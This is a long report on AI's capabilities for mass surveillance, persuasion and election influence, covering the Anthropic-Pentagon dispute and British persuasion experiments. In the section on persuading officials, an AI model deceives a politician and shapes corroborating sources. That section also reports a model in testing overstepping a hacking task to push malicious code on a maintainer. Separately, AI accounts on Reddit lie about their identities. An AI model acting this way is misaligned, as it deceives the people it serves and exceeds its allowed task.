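This filter is very useful for reducing how much staff have to read. It cuts ten million messages to about 100,000, so 125 people can do the work of 12,500. But it is very unreliable for identifying suspects, because an agency that acted on every flag would nearly always be acting against someone harmless. For half the flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 100,000, a thousandth of its actual rate.

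The agency could run the flagged messages through a second, better model. If that model had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 98 real messages and 1,000 false ones would remain, so about one in eleven would be real. But the mistakes won't be independent, because a novelist's plot notes or a joke about bombs would probably fool both models for the same reason. Linking messages to other records helps more because it adds new evidence, but the agency then has to look into the lives of 100,000 people, nearly all of whom it will clear.

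An agency may not know how well its filter works. To measure a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, testers would have to check several hundred thousand harmless messages. The catch rate is also hard to measure, because testers would need to know about the messages the filter missed, real plots are rare, and plotters change their wording.

This limit applies when the agency is looking for something rare. If a million of the ten million messages criticise the government, the same filter catches 990,000 of them and wrongly flags 90,000 others, so 92% of its flags are right. Finding critics is therefore much easier than finding terrorists. Compiling a file on a person the agency can already name is also easier, because it doesn't have to search for a rare target. Many of the uses that worry civil liberties groups require only the ability to read large numbers of documents at low cost.

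### What agencies are known to do

American agencies have wanted this capability for years. The government had official notice of it by 2021 at the latest, before ChatGPT, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, wrote of "ubiquitous AI integration in each stage of the intelligence cycle". By February 2026, national security agencies were using Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and hacking operations, among other things, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump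 Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

The better-documented American cases come from immigration and border control. The ACLU and CDT cite press reports that the State Department used AI to search social media for foreign students with alleged terrorist sympathies, and that the border agency analysed drivers' travel patterns to choose which vehicles officers should stop. A false alarm can lead to someone losing a visa or being searched at the roadside.

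The main outside account for Britain is *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026. It found that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of huge amounts of public and private data, and that the tools can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. Privacy International inferred these uses from leaks, purchasing notices and public statements. Some direct evidence came in 2024, when the heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said their agencies used AI to summarise material and find key information in large amounts of data. They had reason to make their agencies sound modern, and they gave no figures for volume or accuracy.

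Privacy International also reports that in July 2025 the British government allocated another £330 million over four years to a fund for security technologies, which may include AI. The group thinks the new tools could change surveillance as much as the public's move onto an unencrypted internet did in the 1990s. That is a reasonable guess, because reading documents has become cheaper.

The clearest case of a state acting on such flags is in China. Police in Xinjiang used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined records from checkpoints, phones and other sources and marked people as suspicious. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered its mobile app in 2019 and found that unusually high electricity use could prompt an investigation. According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year, the platform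 flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the region's detention camps, and criminally detained 706. The platform mostly linked records, which older software could do, and the authorities used it without waiting for reliable detection.

In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently run from China, whose users had used its models to work on code and sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool. The pitches claimed that the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. That claim came from people trying to sell the tool, so the case is good evidence that someone was building it but weaker evidence that the security services used it.

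### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought publicly over this capability. Anthropic had written bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons into its Pentagon contracts. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree.

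Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work, and that, as far as the company knew, its two exceptions had not hindered military use. He said the Pentagon had threatened to drop Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to force the company to remove its limits under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. He said the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

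Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to stop setting conditions on lawful military work.

Hegseth announced the supply-chain label on 27 February and made it formal on 3 March. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. President Trump also banned Anthropic across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal letter was narrower and, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

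Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and called the measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

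The appeal was partly about what a company can do to a model after selling it. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote off switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old ones. It read the 2018 supply-chain law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working, whatever their motive. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, rather than for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" implies deception because it appears in a list with "sabotage", and that a contractor who openly enforces its terms is not being deceptive. She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

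On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November. The label under the 2018 law therefore remains in force, unlike the one Lin struck down. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

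### What "lawful" covers

The government's case starts with who should decide, since voters can remove a president but have no say over an AI company's terms of service. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. It argued that decisions about war must stay with accountable officials, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the possibility that an overly restricted model would shut down during an operation.

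The Pentagon had in mind an episode in which, according to its memorandum, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. But press reports that Anthropic itself gave the court said it had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Those reports fit poorly with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations", and the discrepancy would give a commander some reason to worry.

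Companies already sell Americans' location and browsing records. Defenders of government purchases argue that if advertisers or foreign spies can buy these records, barring American intelligence agencies from doing the same doesn't protect anyone from the spies. They also note that foreign agents live in the United States and use American phones, so a search for them has to include Americans' data. The Defense Intelligence Agency kept the American location data it bought in a separate database, and staff needed approval to search it.

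Critics reply that the approval came from inside the agency. The ACLU and CDT note that no court or other independent body had to authorise such searches. The NSA has bought records that can reveal which websites people visit. A 2022 panel for the Director of National Intelligence acknowledged that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that smartphones have had the same effect. Each record may reveal little alone, but Amodei argued that AI can now automatically assemble such records into a full picture of anyone's life, and that this is legal only because the law has not caught up.

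Parnell and Amodei could both be right about the law, because Parnell meant surveillance that is already illegal and Amodei meant bulk analysis that the law still permits. A contract that allows every lawful use allows that bulk analysis. Neither man said how many people an agency has to monitor before its surveillance counts as "mass".

The critics have the better argument about the law, because the legal limits on purchased data date from a time when few agencies could have read all of it. But the government has the better argument about who should set the limits, since a supplier's contract is a poor substitute for a statute and ends when the customer changes supplier. The contract would also not have protected people outside the United States, because Anthropic was willing to support lawful surveillance of them.

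### The June 2026 memorandum and outside oversight

On 5 June, two days after Hegseth refused to reconsider the label, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs national security agencies to give their staff the most advanced AI models "without delay" and to buy from several suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or substantially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

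The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the rule, but it does not define which uses are unlawful. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that nobody has settled whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides this. He wants Congress to write the ban into law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits, but doubts that people will trust this administration to keep its promises about accountability.

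Trump's order also rescinded a Biden-era memorandum and its guidance, which had banned some uses of AI, designated others as high-impact, and set minimum steps for managing their risks. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that nothing comparable replaced it. EPIC adds that the new text refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the country. The new memorandum did order a policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, along with a classified annex, so some of the missing rules may exist but not be public.

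Intelligence agencies noticed this capability early because they had more text than they could read and were buying tools to analyze it while many civilian departments were still slow to adopt AI. Outside checks have come later or not at all. Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting information about foreign AI that threatens the United States, but left American agencies' own use of AI mainly to their chains of command. Executive Order 14409, the US order on testing frontier models, does not address surveillance. In Britain, Privacy International found that the government repeatedly exempts the intelligence agencies from many of its AI rules.

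The Anthropic lawsuits have not settled whether an agency may buy the location records of millions of Americans and have a language model read them. The judges had to decide only whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier and whether it had punished the company for its speech. Someone wrongly flagged by a language model reading such records would also struggle to challenge the practice in court, because they would probably never find out they had been flagged.

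## Persuasion measured in experiments

Intelligence agencies rarely publish how well their reading tools work, but the British government has published a good deal about how well AI persuades. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of the institute's research on influence, covering dozens of studies and over 80,000 participants. It reports that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. This result is solid, but it does not show that AI can persuade anyone of anything.

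### How to measure a change of mind

In a typical experiment, participants read statements about a policy, such as raising the state pension age, and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each participant to a conversation with a persuader or to a control group. Afterward, participants rate the same statements again.

Better designs use an "active" control group, which also chats with an AI, but about something unrelated to politics. Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, the persuaded group ends at 52 and the control group ends at 42. The effect is 10 percentage points rather than 12, because two points of the change came from chatting and answering the questions twice. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute the remaining difference to the persuasion.

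An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points or that a fifth of them moved 50, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten switched sides. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, compares the typical shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it, while still preferring wine.

Gausen (2025) points out in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* that whether an argument works depends on who reads it and what they already believed. Gausen works at the AI Security Institute, whose influence team regards randomised trials on people as the gold standard. Such trials cost far more than having a computer grade a model's arguments. The institute's largest contest between AI and human persuaders took seven months and paid participants about £12 an hour.

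### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, from the institute and several universities, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, 2025). The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Conversations with GPT-4o moved people's views 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

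The team then varied one thing at a time to see what raised the effect.

| What the researchers changed | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| A second model picking the most persuasive reply, on open models | 2.3 |
| The same, on leading companies' models | 0.6 |
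| Further training on successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained the "second model", a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model selected one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is probably the study's most important result for governments, because it means someone with a modest budget and an open model could match the persuasiveness of a leading company's product. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not contain the capability.

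Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, though the researchers believed they were the same size. The versions differed in their post-training, the work a company does to shape a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. By comparison, the researchers' statistical model predicted a gain of 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in training computation.

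The small effect of personal information is more surprising. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes a debate experiment in which GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent, and clearly more persuasive when it had a little personal information about the other person. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising arguments, and none added as much as one point. Their result deserves more weight because they had many more participants. But they gave their models only the person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. An agency that had read someone's messages for years would know far more, and these experiments can't show how much that would help.

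The researchers used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to examine 466,769 claims, and found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* warns against concluding that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model told to produce more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material.

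### Against debaters and canvassers

The 2025 study compared models with one another. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, filing their plans publicly before collecting data, so they could not pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

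The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, including immigration, assisted suicide and the monarchy. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

| Human persuaders | Background | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruited online | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Competitors from world championships | 4.6 |
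| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters after practice against the AI | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

The human persuaders were offered bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters could research their issues beforehand, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare. The coaching tool showed debaters how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. All this help narrowed the gap with the AI by only about half a point.

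The researchers then held the AI's messages to an average of 51 words, the same as the debaters', and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Because models don't reliably keep to a word limit, the team reset the target every day. If a model had completed a share *p* of its conversations at an average of *M* words, its target for the rest was (*E* − *pM*) ÷ (1 − *p*), where *E* was the required final average. For example, a model that averaged 61 words halfway through would get a new target of (51 − 30.5) ÷ 0.5 = 41 words.

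The fourth experiment measured donations. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The June 2026 version of the paper reported that the AI's effect on donations was nearly three times that of the canvassers, and the revised November version reported that it was more than three times.

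The donation result shows that AI can change what people do as well as the opinions they report, which earlier work had left in doubt. But the stakes were tiny, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the paper substantially overstates the result because giving away part of a pound may be weak evidence of how people make real donations. AppcoUK's records support that doubt. Its canvassers had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, and those donors gave their own money rather than a bonus they had just received.

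### Why the AI won

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted AI. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for the number of claims, being an AI made a difference of 1.4 points or less, which could be due to chance.

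Participants' ratings fit this explanation. The limits on speed and length lowered their ratings of the strength of the arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Ratings for feeling understood fell by about 7 points, and the AI seemed more human to participants. This pattern would be unexpected if AI's advantage came mainly from warmth or skill at reading people.

The supply of facts probably explains most of the AI's advantage in changing opinions and a smaller part of its advantage in raising money, but the evidence doesn't prove this. Shorter, slower messages carry fewer facts, but they also leave less room for other methods of persuasion. In the donation experiment, participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on appeals to emotion, on getting them to commit to a plan and on four other methods that nobody had told it to use.

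The 2025 study found that simply instructing the AI to supply information persuaded people more than any of the psychological methods it tested, which included storytelling and reframing an issue in the listener's own moral terms. People still moved only part of the way towards the AI's position. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports that the researchers expect psychological limits on how far anyone will move. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* likewise concludes that extreme persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat for now, and recommends more research on the slow influence of AI companions.

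Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A chatbot that supplies 37 facts in 14 minutes falls somewhere between the two, because the reader can inspect any one of them but has no time to check them all. In the 2025 study, the most persuasive models made the most errors. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so a voter could end up better or worse informed depending on the model.

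### Outside the experiment

All of these participants had agreed to have a conversation, whereas a real canvasser first has to get people to talk. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) calls this persuasion on easy mode, because volunteers give their full attention and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly.

A chatbot's overall effect depends heavily on how many voters engage with it. In 2026, one American campaign's texting chatbot got replies from 1.7% of the voters it contacted. If each of them had moved 10 points, the average across everyone contacted would have been 0.17 points. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. The saving is useful but modest, because AI writes arguments almost for free but a campaign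 still has to pay to reach people.

The human experts had the same attentive audience, however, and were still less persuasive than the AI. The easy setting therefore explains the large effects better than it explains the AI's lead. It may explain part of that lead, since presenting many facts helps only if people read them.

Researchers in Zurich tested AI persuasion on unpaid people by secretly running AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch reports that the accounts changed minds about as often as the top 2% of users did. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors who rated the same model's written arguments had placed it at only about the 78th percentile. The accounts also lied freely. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, so deception may add to persuasion in a way that the British experiments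 were not designed to measure. But the forum's members go there to have their minds changed, so they are another audience that is easy to persuade.

Text favours a fast writer. A human debater needed 92 seconds to read a message and type 51 words, which take about 20 seconds to say aloud. Human persuaders also could not use prepared answers, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting and prevented them from typing while they waited for a reply. The AI's lead might shrink on the telephone or in a meeting, where humans could respond faster and an AI could deliver facts only as quickly as someone could listen. The researchers point to other studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, but these did not put AI against experts face to face.

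The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so a 10-point shift became about 4 points. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their later experiments again, five to ten months afterwards for most of those who had discussed policy. Much of the change had gone, whether an AI or a person had caused it. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after a median of four and a half months, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on what they gave. Fading matters little to a campaign in the last days before a vote, but a state that wants to change what a population believes would have to keep the conversations going. The researchers say future work should test whether repetition sustains or compounds the effect.

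Each conversation had only one persuader, while an election has at least two sides. If both sides have equally good AI, their efforts may largely cancel out, as rival advertising often does. Hackenburg and colleagues note that power could then pass to the companies that build the models, since they can decide which positions their models argue for. Clark, in *Import AI 462*, adds that leaving AI persuasion to the market would probably make advertising far more effective, while reserving it for governments would suit authoritarian regimes that want to stay in power. Clark wants a way to monitor how people use AI to persuade.

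Linch places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional, giving real-world results more weight than experiments. This is a reasonable estimate of AI's influence, since a persuader has little influence if nobody listens, but it underestimates AI's skill. The AI beat professional canvassers at canvassing for their own charity, and outside experiments it seems to struggle mostly with getting people to start a conversation.

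### Persuading officials

Shifting a stranger's opinion on the pension age by ten points is very different from getting a minister to dismiss an adviser, because the minister has staff, rivals who will object, and a career to lose. The argument that powerful AI could still sway governments depends little on whether it can win a 14-minute debate.

An AI model could mislead a politician in roughly this way. Officials already use AI models, including on classified networks, and will use them more as the models improve. Officials who ignore good advice do worse, so over time they learn to trust the model. The same model summarises their reports, sorts their messages and helps their staff write briefings. Suppose a politician then gets a false warning from the model that a long-serving adviser is working against them. The politician asks around and finds a critical think-tank paper, angry letters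 from voters and a worried chief of staff, without realising that the same AI shaped all of them. The politician has to be on guard all the time, because the deception needs to succeed only occasionally.

Sceptics reply that governments have always depended on advisers with their own agendas. Technical experts, they say, exaggerate the dangers in their fields and have political biases, and politicians trust them too much or too little. Sceptics accept that this causes problems but point out that it hasn't destroyed democracies. They also expect AI companies to control what their models say on the biggest questions, and they ask for a concrete example of a catastrophe that an AI adviser could cause and a human adviser could not.

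The other side answers that a human adviser reaches only a few people, who still do most of the important thinking themselves. An AI could advise thousands of officials at once, control much of what they read and gradually take over parts of their reasoning. The damage might come from many small decisions rather than one spectacular mistake. A rival AI might expose the lies, but only if it could notice them and had no reason to go along with them.

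Much of this disagreement is about how capable the AI is. The sceptics are thinking of systems somewhat better than those of 2026. They accept that officials would be tempted to defer to a much stronger system on every question of strategy, but they would call that a problem of trustworthy advice rather than persuasion. Their description is better, and it matches *AI 2027*, where the fictional Agent-5 gains influence mainly by being useful.

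The experiments provide little evidence about officials either way, because they measured one conversation between strangers, while the argument about officials depends on trust earned over months. In both cases, someone who gets most of their facts from one source is easier to mislead. But an official can ask a colleague to check a claim, which the participants had little time to do.

In the summer of 2026, during the institute's own testing, a model working on a hacking challenge went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. This is a closer parallel to persuading an official, because the maintainer had a decision to make and was responsible for the result.

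### When persuasion arrived

By the end of 2024, researchers had shown that AI could write about as persuasively as people. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Claude 3 Opus matched human writers on policy issues, and GPT-4's political messages did about as well as those of professional consultants. In another 2024 study, which Linch describes, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. That study did not compare GPT-4 with human persuaders.

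By the end of 2025, researchers had shown what made models more persuasive and had tested them during real elections. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) describes experiments in which an AI argued for a leading candidate in the United States, Canada or Poland. Tadepalli notes that the effects were several times those of typical political advertisements. In December, Gausen put the persuasive effect of frontier models at 12 to 16 points. It was still uncertain whether AI was more persuasive than people, and a 2025 analysis of seven studies by Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference.

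The paper of 16 June 2026 settled that question for text conversations with strangers. AI matched ordinary writers at persuasion in 2024 and surpassed experts in June 2026, two months after Claude Mythos Preview completed its simulated attack on a company network. The second date is probably late, because the experiments began in October 2025 and some of the models were older still. The result is compatible with Altman's forecast of early superhuman persuasion, but he seemed to mean something stronger than beating 19 canvassers by typing faster.

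The British government's own institute funded the experiments and helped run them, so the government learned of the capability the day it arrived and had begun monitoring well before then. The institute has released 24 example conversations and withholds the rest, partly to protect personal information and partly because someone could use transcripts labeled with their persuasive effects to train a more persuasive model.

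## Political manipulation in elections and influence operations

Political manipulation means using AI covertly or deceptively to change political opinions, votes or decisions. The British experiments showed that AI can be more persuasive than a professional canvasser in a text chat with a willing stranger. By late 2026, American campaigns, foreign governments and propagandists for hire were using AI on the public, but no public evidence showed that it had decided an election. This is probably both because the effects are small and because nobody can measure them well.

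### The "first AI election"

The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says the 2024 US presidential election was supposed to be the "first AI election". Experts warned that AI could flood voters with fabricated evidence of fraud and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). In January 2024, a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that such calls were illegal without the recipient's consent.

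The expected surge in AI-generated election misinformation did not happen. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content about politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers found during the year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive anyone, and people could have made something similar to the rest cheaply without AI. Meta's figure leaves out any fakes the fact-checkers missed, but they would have had to miss an enormous number for AI content to make up a large share of the misinformation.

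American intelligence agencies had reached much the same view before the vote. In September 2024 they called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool". The government was clearly on notice by then, and the assessment has held up fairly well.

### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

Ordinary campaign advertising changed much more between 2024 and 2026 than foreign propaganda did. By early September 2026, Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reported that the project's count had reached 220 ads and at least $137 million by mid-October. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026)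 put the total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 cycle, which implies that the earlier figure was only about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads.

The $187 million is what advertisers paid to promote the ads. Most of them would presumably have bought the same airtime for ads made with cameras and actors, so the figure shows how quickly campaigns adopted AI tools but is little evidence of whether the ads worked. It also mixes harmless uses with deceptive ones, because an ad with an AI-made sunset counts as much as one with a fabricated speech.

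Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported in October that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no notice that AI had made any part of them. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute this to a patchwork of state laws. The true share is probably higher, since researchers are most likely to overlook realistic videos without labels.

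Some of the ads were misleading. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes AI-made ads in which a conservative nonprofit distorted the words and positions of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. The nonprofit was an American group campaigning openly, but in October Talarico was also the target of a covert attack.

### The Talarico video

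On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a man said he was a former student of Talarico's and accused him of misconduct. The accusation was false, and the video was probably AI-generated. The man whose name it used said he was not the person on screen, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). More than 850,000 people saw the video in the first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

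The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt, reports that Graphika, a social network analysis company, and other independent researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for videos of fake whistleblowers. The group had made a very similar false accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president. But almost 24 hours after the video came out, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating its claim to people who asked about it. AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, was also repeating the claim, citing sources that did not mention the matter.

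Brandt explains this as a "data void". When a claim is a few hours old, almost nothing reliable has been written about it, so a chatbot that searches the web finds mainly material from the people spreading it. Search engines have had this problem for years, but a chatbot gives the reader a direct answer from a familiar product, and the reader may never see that the claim came from an anonymous account. Brandt doubts that Storm-1516 was aiming at the chatbots and thinks it may have got lucky.

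The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August. The chatbots consistently pushed back against well-known election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves (Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Both findings fit the Talarico case. A model can draw on many published rebuttals of old falsehoods, but none exist for a new video.

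### What influence operations produced, and how far it spread

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert, effort to shape opinion in a target population. The most detailed public reports on AI in such operations come from OpenAI, which bans the accounts it catches and describes how they were used. The table separates what the operators made from what is known about who saw it.

| Operation and date of report | Output | Known reach |
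|---|---|---|
| Stop News, Russia, 2025 | 56 TikTok and 50 YouTube videos with an AI newsreader | About 255,000 YouTube views; no sign that others shared or cited the videos |
| Two Chinese networks, June 2026 | Short comments and cartoons in English, Chinese, Italian and Japanese | Little or no response to most posts |
| International Burke Institute, Russia, August 2026 | A supposed think tank and an index of countries' "sovereignty" | Relatively small audiences |
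| "Bogus Bylines", Iran, October 2026 | Almost 100 articles by seven invented journalists | Real outlets published them |
| "Dark Clark", Russia, October 2026 | A front research centre, forged official emails, fake leaks | An event at a school in Peru; a reaction from a Polish politician |

OpenAI grades influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now OpenAI's principal investigator, devised in 2020. An operation scores 1 if it stays on one platform, 3 if it spreads to real users on several platforms, 5 if celebrities or politicians amplify it, and 6 if it provokes a change of policy or a call for violence. The scale measures how far a message spreads, so an operation could score 5 without changing any votes.

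None of the first five influence operations that OpenAI exposed, in May 2024, scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the Burke Institute, whose operators had copied and misattributed academic work, scored at the low end of 3 in August 2026. In October, OpenAI gave Dark Clark its first 5 (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026)).

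The Russian operation Dark Clark is poor evidence that AI propaganda is steadily getting better. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. At least one such event took place. After a Polish news site wrote about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to anyone who professed support for Bandera. The trick needed an email address and some knowledge of Polish history. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their bosses, in which they took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

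AI helped the Iranian operation more than the Chinese networks, which already had plenty of comments but few readers. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles, and good prose helps persuade editors. The London-based Middle East Monitor alone published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to write so convincingly a few years earlier. OpenAI also found that planting stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than posting from fake accounts.

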